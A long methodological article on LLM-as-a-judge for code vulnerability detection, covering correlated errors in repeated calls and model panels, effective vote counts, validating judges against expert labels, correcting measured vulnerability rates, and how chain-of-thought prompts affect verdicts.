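The judge's usual verdict on the third item is wrong. A single call has a one in five chance of being right, but combining 25 calls almost always gives the wrong verdict.

On average, the judge in the table gains much less from repeated calls than it would if the theorem's assumptions held. A judge with a 0.55 chance of being right on every item would also score 55% with one call, but 25 calls would raise its score to 69% and unlimited calls to 100%. The judge in the table can never score above 67%, because it always gets the third item wrong.

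The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes this as a general dilemma. Voters who never influence each other can still share causes of error, such as misleading evidence. Considering each set of circumstances separately removes the effect of shared causes, so it is plausible that the votes are independent, but in some circumstances most voters will be wrong. Averaging over all circumstances makes it plausible that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, but then the votes are no longer independent. For a security judge, the misleading evidence is often the code itself. In the Snyk project, for example, the models reported the same false SQL injection in all 25 runs.

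Stable errors are common in other judging tasks too. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) put each question to twelve models several times, reordering the candidate answers each time. Depending on the model, 12% to 27% of questions got the same wrong answer every time. GPT-6.1-sol, one of the newest models tested, was wrong on 21.5% of the questions where it gave the same answer every time.

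A bias can also make a judge more repeatable. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) tested a judge on software-engineering tasks and found that its preferences on test generation were close to random. Cues in wording or tone could make an uncertain judge highly consistent and systematically biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that two of 21 judges were strongly biased by the order of the answers even though they scored above 0.95 on repeatability.

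### How many votes the calls are worth

Votes that share errors carry less information than the same number of independent votes. The effective number of votes estimates how much less:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *k* is the number of votes and *r* is the correlation of their errors. To find *r*, code each vote as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, calculate the correlation between every pair of voters across the items, and take the average. For repeated calls to one judge, this is the intraclass correlation, calculated on errors instead of verdicts.

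If *r* is 0, every vote counts as an independent vote, and if *r* is 1, all the votes together count as one. At *r* = 0.4, nine votes are equivalent to 9 / 4.2, or about 2.1, independent votes. A hundred are equivalent to 2.46, and adding more can never raise the total above 1/*r*, or 2.5. In the three-item example, *r* is 0.33, so the 25 calls are equivalent to about 2.8 independent votes.

The effective number of votes describes how precisely the votes measure an average, not how often the majority is right. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) altered the reference labels in a set of 2,000 pairs of answers so that a subgroup of their ten judges failed together. The effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0 even though the majority decisions had become less reliable.

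In security, it helps to calculate *r* separately for flawed and safe items. Two judges that call most code vulnerable will both make most of their errors on safe code. Their errors will therefore look correlated across the whole test set, even if the judges have nothing else in common.

### The beta-binomial model

A model that predicts the accuracy of the vote directly is more useful for deciding whether to pay for extra calls. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a July 2026 audit of language-model judges, use the beta-binomial model, which has two steps. For each item, it draws the judge's chance *q* of being right from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It then treats the *k* calls on that item as independent draws with chance *q*. The judge's average accuracy *p* and the error correlation *r* determine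 the curve:

*q* ~ Beta(*ps*, (1 − *p*)*s*), with *s* = 1/*r* − 1.

When *r* is close to 0, *s* is large and *q* hardly varies between items, so the model gives the same result as Condorcet's theorem. When *r* is close to 1, almost every *q* is near 0 or 1. Repeated calls then nearly always agree, and voting changes nothing. The probability that exactly *j* of *k* calls are right is

P(*j*) = C(*k*, *j*) B(*ps* + *j*, (1 − *p*)*s* + *k* − *j*) / B(*ps*, (1 − *p*)*s*),

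where B is the beta function, which most statistical software includes. Adding up P(*j*) for every *j* above *k*/2 gives the accuracy of the majority.

The next table uses the model to show how optimistic the earlier figures for five independent calls were. It keeps the same judge and the 5% share of vulnerable functions, and applies the model separately to flawed and safe functions, with an illustrative *r* of 0.5 for each. The last column gives the earlier precision for comparison.

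| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Precision if calls were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 0.70 | 0.20 | 16% | 16% |
| 1 of 5 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 11% | 7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 17% | 43% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 29% | 97% |

When errors are correlated, a majority vote over five calls is barely better than a single call. When all five calls flag a function, they are right 29% of the time, instead of the 97% expected if errors were independent, because the judge flags some safe functions on almost every call.

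Yang and colleagues tested the beta-binomial model on judges that chose the better of two answers in two general test sets, LLMBar and PandaLM. They sampled each judge repeatedly at temperature 0.7. Predictions that assumed independence missed the vote's actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, compared with 0.8 and 0.4 for the beta-binomial model. That model had an advantage because Yang and colleagues estimated *r* from the jury's own votes. The result shows that correlation accounts for the shortfall, but it is weaker evidence that the model can predict results on new items.

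On LLMBar, the correlations were 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of pairs with one call, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. (For a judge below 50%, the jury theorem predicts a decline, but this rise amounts to only about eight of the 419 pairs.)

Voting helps more when calls share fewer errors. With an error correlation between 0.3 and 0.4, the beta-binomial model gives about the same gain that Haldar and Hockenmaier saw with DeepSeek-R1.

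### Nine judges, about two votes

Asking different models might avoid the mistakes that repeated calls to one judge share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main tasks tested natural language inference, not security. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each of these items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as the correct answer. A fourth dataset, RewardBench, asks which of two responses is better.

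Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset and ran every judge at temperature 0. To estimate what independent judges would have scored, Kohli simulated votes with each judge's actual error rates and, on the three inference datasets, adjusted for item difficulty.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Predicted if independent | Panel majority | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 94.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
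| SNLI | 2.35 | 91.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 96.3% | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 99.5% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The mean error correlation on MNLI was 0.391. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

Comparing the panel with the best judge is a little unfair, because nobody can tell which judge is best without labelled items. The average judge scored 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel did better than picking a judge at random would on average.

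Choosing models from different companies did not help much. Pairs from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that sharing a developer or base architecture substantially increases error correlation, but also that more accurate models have more correlated errors. A panel of the best model from each company may therefore share more errors than its mix of companies suggests. In Kohli's test, such a panel of seven was worth 1.93 votes, less than the original panel of nine was worth.

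Kohli then tried to recover the lost accuracy by weighting the votes. One scheme used the correct labels to give more weight to more accurate judges. Another, the Dawid-Skene method, estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without labels. These schemes closed at most 10.5% of the gap between the panel and the prediction for independent judges, and on MNLI, Dawid-Skene did worse than a plain majority vote. The often-quoted limit of 11% excludes a scheme based on the correlations between judges. That scheme closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

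Weighting achieves so little because it only changes how much each judge's vote counts. It cannot correct an item that all nine judges got wrong. It also changes few results when the judges are similarly accurate, as they were on MNLI, where their accuracy ranged from 64% to 72%. Dawid-Skene also infers accuracy from agreement, so judges that share a mistake can look more accurate than they are.

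Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But on 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine votes were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation on MNLI from 0.391 to 0.456. Kohli notes that code review could give different results.

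### Panels in security studies

Two studies have used panels of models on security tasks, and neither measured how much the judges' errors overlap. In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested whether vague programming requests lead to less secure code. They gave ten models requests at four levels of precision, from an expert engineer's specification to a novice's vague and sometimes contradictory wishes. None of the requests mentioned security. In the main results, an automated review based on expert checklists found access-control flaws in 13.6% of programs at the most precise level and 49.8% at the vaguest.

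The researchers then re-estimated the vulnerability rates by majority vote of three judges, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o and Grok-3. The trend held, with the sharpest rise between the two vaguest levels. They reasonably conclude that differences between individual judges did not cause the trend, but a majority vote would not correct an error that all three judges share.

If the three judges raise false alarms equally often at every level, the rates are too high but the trend may still be real. If they raise more false alarms on the kind of code that vague requests produce, they could create part of the trend. Checking a sample of verdicts at each level against expert labels would show which is happening. GPT-4o and Grok-3 were also among the ten models that wrote the code, so any preference they have for their own code could affect the comparison between models.

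*Does Teaming-Up LLMs Improve Secure Code Generation?* (Sabir, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten pipelines for writing, checking and repairing code, using older and mostly small models, including CodeLlama-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. The table shows the share of final programs that CodeQL passed as secure on two sets of about 110 tasks.

| How the pipeline checks code | SecLLMEval | SecLLMHolmes |
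|---|---|---|
| One model | 61.4% | 77.4% |
| Majority vote of several models | 57.1% | 79.3% |
| Several models verify each other's work | 70.5% | 79.3% |
| Several models debate | 68.8% | 78.3% |
| Several models with CodeQL, best result | 95.5% | 98.1% |
| Hybrid of CodeQL and cross-verification | 97.3% | 99.1% |

The majority vote judged about five fewer programs correctly than a single model on one set and about two more on the other, so these figures give little reason to prefer the vote. Cross-verification did better, but only on SecLLMEval.

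The large advantage of the CodeQL pipelines is partly circular, because they use CodeQL to pick out or repair insecure programs and CodeQL then grades the result. The high scores show that the pipelines are good at producing code that CodeQL accepts, but that code may still have flaws CodeQL can't detect.

The same study tested detection on its own by combining four models' verdicts on code with known flaws. Flagging code when any model flagged it gave a recall of only 0.42 and a precision of 0.16. Majority and weighted votes had a precision of about 0.51 and an F1 of 0.36 to 0.37, which implies a recall of roughly 0.28. The better single models had F1 scores of up to about 0.35, though Sabir and colleagues call the votes' results a significant improvement over single models.

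The votes had a recall of 0.96 on SQL injection but rarely detected integer overflows, out-of-bounds writes or null-pointer errors. The any-positive rule rarely detected them either, since no way of counting votes can recover a flaw that every judge on the panel misses.

### A mixed panel or one strong judge

The best argument for a mixed panel is that a second model may detect what the first always misses, while another call to the first almost never will. A panel also protects an evaluator who does not know which judge is best. The potential gain is large in some fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of questions, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer.

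A majority vote of those 15 models, however, scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Weaker judges can outvote a strong one, and each adds to the cost. The judges on a panel can also share a bias. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Consensus* that judges approve work too readily and that majority voting does not fully correct this. They propose letting a minority of judges veto an approval. In security, a veto would work like an any-positive or 2-of-*k* rule and would bring the same extra false alarms.

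Strong judges also share many of their remaining errors. On general preference questions from RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which makes their three votes equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Between strong and weak models, the correlation was only about 0.07. A mixed panel of six strong and five weak models was therefore equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, but its majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel was right more often, on 71.3% of pairs compared with 68.0%.

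These results favour starting with the strongest available judge and adding another only if it corrects more errors than it introduces. Testing this requires repeated verdicts from every candidate judge on the same expert-labelled functions, with each verdict recorded. The evaluator should use half of the functions to choose the best single judge and the best panel, then compare the two at equal cost on the other half.

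The most informative cases for deciding whether to add a second judge are those the strong judge usually calls safe. Suppose the strong judge misses 20 of 100 flawed functions and passes 90 of 100 safe ones. A second judge flags 8 of the 20 missed flaws and 9 of the 90 safe functions. Flagging every function that either judge flags would add 8 percentage points to recall and 9 to the false-positive rate. Among 1,000 functions of which 5% are vulnerable, that means finding four more flaws and raising about 86 more false alarms, or about 21 false alarms for each extra flaw. The second judge is worth adding if missing a flaw is worse than raising 21 false alarms, and if more calls to the strong judge would not find those flaws for less money.

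## Checking a judge against expert labels

Repeated calls cannot reveal an error that a judge makes every time. To find such errors, an evaluator needs labels from security experts who have not seen the judge's answers. The evaluator can compare the judge's answers with those labels to measure its recall and false-positive rate, then use both to estimate the error in a measured vulnerability rate.

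### Choosing the items

The labeled sample has to include items the judge called safe, because experts may find flaws in them that the judge missed. Labeling only the flagged items may add little work, since someone may have to read them anyway, but it measures only the judge's precision.

Suppose a judge flags 200 of 1,000 programs. Experts label 100 of the flagged programs and find 36 real flaws. They also label 100 of the 800 programs that the judge marked safe and find two. Each flagged program in the sample represents two programs and each "safe" one represents eight, so the judge caught about 72 flaws and missed about 16. Its recall is 72 out of 88, or 82%, and its false-positive rate is 128 out of 912, or 14%. Without these weights, recall would come out at 36 out of 38, or 95%, and the false-positive rate at 64 out of 162, or 40%.

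The recall estimate depends heavily on those two missed flaws. Finding two among 100 programs called safe is compatible with a true share of 0.2% to 7%, which would put recall between 56% and 97%. Labelling more of the "safe" programs would narrow that range far more than labelling more flagged ones.

The sample should come from the code that the judge will assess. Labels derived from security fixes take less work to produce, but they need checking too. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, kept only functions that the fix or the public description of the flaw clearly singled out. When they read 60 of these, they still discarded ten because the flaw was elsewhere.

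### Labelling them

Two annotators should label every item independently, without seeing the judge's verdict, its explanation or the name of the model that wrote the code. A fluent explanation of a nonexistent flaw could sway a reviewer. The evaluator should record how often the two annotators agree before they discuss their labels. A third expert can settle any disagreements that remain after discussion. If the experts initially disagree with each other on one item in ten, a judge that disagrees with the final labels equally often may be no worse than they are.

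The annotators also need enough of the surrounding code. Liu and Böhme read the first finding their detection tool reported for each of 50 functions and judged 37 to be real and 13 to be false alarms. In ten of the 13, code outside the function already prevented the attack. An annotator who saw only the function might well have called those ten real. The instructions therefore have to state whether "vulnerable" describes the function alone or the program that contains it.

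The evaluator should report recall separately for each type of flaw, because recall can differ between types as much as Sabir and colleagues found between SQL injections and integer overflows. Overall recall also depends on the mix of flaws. A judge that catches 90% of injections and 40% of access-control flaws has an overall recall of 85% if nine in ten flaws are injections, and 65% if half of them are.

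A check against expert labels applies only to the prompt, model version, number of calls and voting rule used in that check. In *Bias in the Loop*, one distracting cue in the prompt lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy on a test-writing task from 77% to 63%, although the code had not changed. If the evaluator improves the prompt after seeing the judge's mistakes, the new version needs to be checked on a fresh set of labelled items.

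### What published checks have found

*CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often seven models write insecure cryptographic Python code. GPT-4o judged each program several times, and the majority verdict was final. The researchers first tested the judge on pairs of secure and flawed reference solutions and revised its prompt when it made systematic errors. They then compared its verdicts on 210 generated programs with expert labels. Accuracy was 85.65%, precision 86.92%, recall 85.32% and Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, 0.772.

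The first three figures fit only one plausible set of counts: 93 flaws caught, 16 missed, 14 false alarms and 86 safe programs passed. The false-positive rate is therefore 14%. These counts cover 209 programs, and the remaining one may have had no usable verdict, since the prompt allows the judge to answer "unknown".

The reported kappa of 0.772 doesn't match those counts, which give 0.713. Two-way verdicts with 85.65% accuracy can't give a kappa above about 0.72, because their chance agreement is always at least 49%, and a kappa of 0.772 would require 37%. Perhaps the kappa measures agreement on a question with more possible answers, such as which of the benchmark's 17 categories a flaw belongs to, or it could be a mistake. The paper describes it only as agreement between the judge and the experts, so the recall and false-positive rate are safer to use.

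It is also unclear how well the sample represents the benchmark. Manolov and colleagues say they audited 9.33% of the judged programs, but the 210 programs they audited are 9.33% of one model's 2,250 programs and 1.3% of all seven models' output. The judge flagged 51% of the audited programs and about 74% of programs overall. Either the researchers balanced the sample on purpose or most of it came from Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, the only model whose programs were flagged at a rate near 51%.

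*Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied models that look up example code before writing their own. The judge, DeepSeek-V2.5, first extracted how known flaws arise and how developers fix them, then looked for the same patterns in new programs. Two authors independently reviewed a sample in each of four languages. The paper's text gives the judge's accuracy as 77% to 81%, but its results table shows a wider range. The last column below can be calculated from the other figures.

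| Language | Programs | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 95 | 76% | 78% | 80% | About 27% |
| C++ | 81 | 72% | 79% | 84% | About 50% |
| Java | 93 | 79% | 75% | 81% | About 17% |
| Python | 91 | 84% | 78% | 85% | About 11% |

The judge has the same F1 score, 0.81, on C++ and Python, even though it apparently raised false alarms on half of the safe C++ programs and only a ninth of the safe Python ones. F1 doesn't count safe items that the judge correctly passes, so it doesn't reflect this difference. Lin and colleagues chose sample sizes that give a margin of error of about ten points for accuracy, but the C++ false-positive rate is based on fewer than 20 safe programs.

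Another reason to doubt the C++ row is that its figures imply the judge flagged roughly 72% of the sampled programs, while the paper reports a rate of 48% for C++ in the same setting. A random sample of 81 programs would be very unlikely to differ that much from the reported rate.

A follow-up from the same university, *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), tested a judge and a static analyser against human labels on 100 Python snippets written by GPT-4o. Two reviewers who were not among the authors labelled the snippets independently and discussed their disagreements. The judge had a recall of 71.2% and a false-positive rate of 22.9%. Bandit, a widely used static analyser for Python, had a recall of 21.2% and a false-positive rate of 6.2%.

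Li and colleagues conclude that the judge comes close to human analysis, but it was wrong about 26 of the 100 snippets. It missed 15 flaws and raised 11 false alarms. These errors nearly cancelled out in the total, so the judge flagged 48 snippets and the reviewers 52. With the same error rates, they would not cancel out in sets with far fewer or far more vulnerable snippets. The judge would flag about 33% of a set in which 20% of snippets are vulnerable, and about 62% of a set in which 80% are.

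The highest agreement comes from Liu and Böhme's October 2026 paper, where the judge, GPT-5.4, had an easier task. It received the public description of a known flaw, the fix and the developers' explanation of it, and decided whether a tool's finding described the same flaw. Two doctoral students in security labelled 50 findings without seeing the judge's decisions. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the judge on 48.

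The judge's agreement with the annotators on 48 of 50 findings is less impressive than it looks, because most findings did not match a known flaw. Across the full study, the tools reported 912 findings, about 122 of which matched known flaws. A random sample of 50 would contain around seven matches, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the annotators about 43 times. Both of the judge's errors were real matches that it rejected. The researchers checked every match that the judge accepted in the full study and found only one wrong.

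### Correcting a measured vulnerability rate

Once the error rates are known, a short calculation corrects the vulnerability rate. Let *p* be the true share of vulnerable programs, *r* the judge's recall and *s* its specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate. The judge flags a share *r* of the vulnerable programs and a share 1 − *s* of the safe ones, so the observed rate *o* is

*o* = *p r* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*).

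Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives *o* = *p*(*r* + *s* − 1) + (1 − *s*), and therefore

*p* = (*o* + *s* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the estimator needs a judge that flags vulnerable code more often than safe code. Otherwise, the denominator is zero or negative.

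With a recall of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.86, close to those in the *CIPHER* audit, the denominator is 0.71. An observed rate of 20% then implies a true rate of 0.06 / 0.71, or about 8.5%. At that rate, about 85 of 1,000 programs are vulnerable, and the judge flags 72 of those along with 128 safe ones. An observed rate of 40% implies a true rate of 0.26 / 0.71, or about 37%, which is more than four times as high.

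This judge overstates the vulnerability rate when fewer than about 48% of programs are vulnerable and understates it when more are. A judge with low recall can give a rate that is far too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge of transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns. In its illustrative calculation, an observed rate of 10% corresponds to a true rate of 29% to 56%. The paper argues that, without independent human labels, an observed rate of zero sets no upper limit on the true rate.

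### Why the correction widens the interval

Dividing by 0.71 makes every sampling error 1.4 times as large. The recall and specificity are also estimates, with errors of their own. If all three estimates come from separate samples, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

√(Var(*o*) + *p*² Var(*r*) + (1 − *p*)² Var(*s*)) / (*r* + *s* − 1).

The table applies this to 500 judged programs, with recall measured on 100 vulnerable items and specificity on 100 safe ones.

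| Observed rate | 95% interval before correction | Corrected rate | 95% interval after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% to 24% | 8.5% | 0% to 19% |
| 40% | 36% to 44% | 37% | 27% to 46% |

The narrow interval for the 20% rate is misleading because it doesn't include the corrected estimate. The corrected estimate's interval is wide mostly because specificity is uncertain. Nearly all the programs are safe, so a small error in the false-positive rate affects nearly all of them. Judging an unlimited number of programs would reduce the standard error only from 5.2 to 4.5 points, while labelling 400 safe items instead of 100 would reduce it to 3.4.

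The problem is worse for weaker judges. In Li and colleagues' test, Bandit's recall plus specificity minus one is only 0.15, so the correction would multiply errors by almost seven. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected rate becomes unstable in such cases.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for the corrected rate's confidence interval and a way to allocate expert labels that narrows it. A bootstrap can also produce the interval. In each of 10,000 rounds, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, resamples the papers, redraws the judge's recall and specificity, and recalculates the corrected rate.

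### When the judge treats models differently

Using a single correction for several models assumes that the judge has the same error rates on all of them. Suppose two models each write vulnerable code 20% of the time, and the judge's recall is 0.85 for both. Its false-positive rate is 14% on the first model's safe programs and 24% on the second's, which are longer and use more unusual constructions. The judge would then flag 28% of the first model's programs and 36% of the second's.

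If the evaluator corrects both with the first model's error rates, the results are 20% and 31%. The models are equally secure, but the correction widens the false gap between them from 8 points to 11.

Manolov and colleagues argue that judge errors mainly affect the absolute rates in *CIPHER* and matter less for comparisons, because the same judge scored every model. That follows only if the judge's error rates are the same for every model, and the researchers note that GPT-4o may share errors with the GPT models it judges. The published rates also give some reason for doubt. With a recall of 85%, the judge should flag at most 85% of a model's programs, even if all of them are vulnerable, but it flagged 89.1% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The correction therefore puts the share of vulnerable programs at an impossible 105%. The audit may have underestimated recall by chance, or the judge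 may catch more of the flaws in Claude's code.

The remedy is for experts to label a random sample of each model's programs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes PPI++, a method that uses such samples. It starts with the share of the sample that the experts find vulnerable, then adds the judge's rate on all the model's programs minus its rate on the sample. If the experts find 30% of the sample vulnerable, and the judge flags 40% of the sample but 45% of all the programs, the full adjustment gives 35%. The method can apply only part of the adjustment if that reduces the error.

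### When to run an exploit instead

An exploit test should replace the judge when the code can run, the test is affordable, and a program can observe the flaw's effect. If the attack succeeds, nobody has to estimate a false-positive rate.

Testing a judge against expert labels matters most when flaws are rare, because most of the flaws the judge reports are then false alarms. It also matters when two models score so closely that a small difference in the judge's errors could reverse their ranking.

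Some code is hard to check by running tests. Lin and colleagues used a judge partly because their generated functions came without the surrounding project and were hard to compile. Weak cryptography also needs a judge, and SecCodeBench-V2 uses one for it. Programs that pass every test may need one too, since the tests can miss an attack.

*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits set for them, combines both methods. It first counts the violations that a program can verify, then has a judge review the remaining cases. Suppose we did the same for code, and exploits succeeded against 10% of programs while the judge flagged 20% of the other 90%. The combined rate would be 28%, and correcting for the judge's errors with the recall and specificity above would lower it to about 18%. *ScopeBench* reports the uncorrected rate as its main result, next to the share that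 the program verified, and treats the corrected rate as a sensitivity analysis.

This calculation needs the judge's recall and specificity on programs that passed the exploit tests. The tests will already have caught many of the obvious flaws, so the judge's recall is probably lower on these programs than on the full set.

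## What chain-of-thought prompts add to the detection of flaws

A language model computes each token from everything before it, so the text a judge generates before its verdict can change the verdict. Suppose a judge that answers immediately labels the flawed `find_user` vulnerable in 60% of calls. When it reasons first, the reasoning in 80% of calls includes the fact that line 2 pastes the visitor's text into the command, and the judge then answers "vulnerable" with probability 0.98. In the other 20%, the reasoning includes the false claim that the database library cleans the text, and the judge then answers "vulnerable" with probability 0.05. Its recall on this function rises to 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.05, or about 79%. If the false claim appeared in 80% of calls and the correct observation in 20%, recall would fall to about 24%.

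Reasoning that comes after the verdict can't have this effect. The prompt itself still can, because the judge reads it before answering, and a list of dangers in the prompt may make "vulnerable" a more likely first word. But the steps the judge goes on to write only explain a verdict it has already given. (Models with built-in reasoning are different, because they reason before the first word of the visible answer.)

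### What the prompts ask for

Researchers use the term "chain of thought" for quite different prompts:

- A generic prompt tells the judge to think step by step and leaves the choice of steps to it.
- A security checklist names things to examine, such as memory safety or input checks. For `find_user`, it would make the judge ask whether anything validates the name.
- A data-flow prompt tells the judge to follow outside input through the code. In `find_user`, the name comes from the visitor, enters the command on line 2 and reaches the database on line 3.
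- Worked examples show the judge other pieces of code with the right verdicts, either alone or with the reasoning that leads to them.

Many prompts combine several steps. Kaniewski and colleagues describe a pipeline in which, before looking for flaws, the model summarises the function, writes its own checklist of possible flaws and identifies the outside code it needs to see.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting of Large Language Models for Discovering and Fixing Software Vulnerabilities* (2024) introduced vulnerability-semantics prompting, which combines worked examples with data flow, in response to simple prompts that left the whole analysis to the model. In one of its examples, a C function reads a number from its input and then writes that many entries into an array of fixed size. A generic line-by-line account would describe every statement, including several unrelated to the array. The vulnerability-semantics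 account follows only the number, from the input to the loop that writes to the array, and shows that it may exceed the array's size.

### Five prompts on the same code

Camarato, Hmaiti and colleagues (2026), in *PromptAudit*, ran the most controlled comparison of prompts for flaw detection. They collected the files that developers changed to fix 1,000 vulnerabilities listed in CVE, a public register. This gave them 6,074 samples in 16 programming languages, half from before the fix and half from after. Five open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters or fewer judged the samples: Mistral, Gemma, CodeLlama, Falcon and DeepSeek-Coder. All ran at temperature 0.2, and the same software read their verdicts.

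The zero-shot prompt asked for a verdict and discouraged step-by-step reasoning. The few-shot prompt added labelled examples without reasoning. The chain-of-thought prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and gave a short checklist covering inputs, validation, memory and logic. The adaptive prompt asked for detailed reasoning only on complex code. In the fifth condition, the judge answered the adaptive prompt five times and the researchers took a majority vote, a form of self-consistency.

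The table shows averages over the five models. The last two columns come from the published counts of right and wrong verdicts.

| Prompt | F1 | Abstentions | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.401 | 7.8% | 41.3% | 41.6% |
| Few-shot | 0.430 | 11.2% | 43.3% | 41.7% |
| Chain of thought | 0.465 | 7.3% | 45.9% | 45.1% |
| Adaptive chain of thought | 0.287 | 10.7% | 21.3% | 21.5% |
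| Five votes, adaptive prompt | 0.420 | 55.2% | 37.0% | 35.4% |

The chain-of-thought prompt had the highest F1, even after Camarato and colleagues reduced each score in proportion to the judge's abstentions. But under every prompt, the judges flagged repaired files almost as often as flawed ones. Flagging 46% of the files at random would do about as well as the average judge with the chain-of-thought prompt.

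### Finding more flaws by flagging more code

A prompt can raise recall by helping the judge tell flawed code from safe code, or by making it more likely to answer "vulnerable" whether or not the code is flawed. Comparing the changes in recall and the false-positive rate distinguishes these effects. If both rise by the same amount, the judge has only become more likely to flag code.

A high F1 doesn't show that a judge can tell flawed files from repaired ones. CodeLlama with the zero-shot prompt had the highest F1 in the study, 0.627, with a recall of 0.865 and a precision of 0.492. When half the items are vulnerable, the false-positive rate equals recall × (1 − precision) / precision, or 0.865 × 0.508 / 0.492 = 0.89 here, so the judge flagged repaired files slightly more often than flawed ones. Calling every file vulnerable would have given a higher F1 of 0.667.

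This pattern holds for all 25 combinations of model and prompt. Recall was never more than four percentage points above the false-positive rate, and in 12 combinations it was below it. Precision was between 0.48 and 0.55 in every combination except Gemma with the few-shot prompt, which reached 0.646 but flagged only about 5% of all files.

The chain-of-thought prompt's higher average F1 is also due entirely to Gemma. Gemma's recall rose from 6% with the zero-shot prompt to 42% with chain of thought, but its false-positive rate also rose, from 5% to 44%. Without Gemma, the average F1 would be 0.473 for zero-shot and 0.468 for chain of thought.

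Camarato and colleagues draw much the same conclusion. They compare choosing a prompt to moving a hidden decision threshold, and they warn that a higher F1 often reflects more aggressive labelling. They don't claim to measure the models' absolute performance, because labels taken from security fixes are noisy. Better labels might reveal some ability to tell flawed code from sound code that these labels hide.

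Reversing the question is another way to check how readily a model flags code as flawed. *Prompt-Enhanced Software Vulnerability Detection Using ChatGPT* (2023) did this to find out whether ChatGPT was reacting to a word such as "buggy" in the prompt instead of analysing the function. If a model answers "no" to both versions of the question, its verdict depends on the wording and not on the code.

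### When the verdict comes first

By default, Camarato and colleagues had the judge put its verdict on the first line and any explanation after it. In the main results, the chain-of-thought steps therefore came too late to influence the verdict, except when the first line had no readable verdict and the software searched the rest of the answer. The researchers also capped every answer at 250 tokens, which leaves little room to work through a long file.

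To test whether the order mattered, the researchers repeated the comparison on 1,232 samples with the verdict on the last line. Abstentions rose from 9.2% to 32.6%, probably in part because many answers reached the token limit before giving a verdict. With the chain-of-thought prompt, Mistral's abstentions rose from 0.2% to 50%. The paper reports that the average F1 fell from 0.403 to 0.344, although its figures for individual models average 0.388 and 0.359. The next table averages those figures for each prompt.

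| Prompt | F1, verdict first | F1, verdict last |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.367 | 0.420 |
| Few-shot | 0.351 | 0.331 |
| Chain of thought | 0.522 | 0.459 |
| Adaptive chain of thought | 0.352 | 0.295 |
| Five votes, adaptive prompt | 0.350 | 0.289 |

Chain-of-thought prompts scored 0.156 higher than zero-shot prompts when the reasoning steps could not affect the verdict, but only 0.039 higher when they could. If the reasoning caused the lead, we would expect a larger lead when the steps could affect the verdict. The prompt's wording, which includes a checklist of risks, is the likelier cause. The comparison is imperfect because the zero-shot prompt also allowed a brief explanation before a last-line verdict, and because the token limit hurts long reasoning most.

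Camarato and colleagues write that the test does not support the view that verdict-first explanations merely justify a verdict after the fact. But a verdict can't depend on an explanation the model hasn't written yet. The test does show that moving the verdict to the end doesn't help if the judge then runs out of tokens. A fair test of written reasoning would need a much higher token limit.

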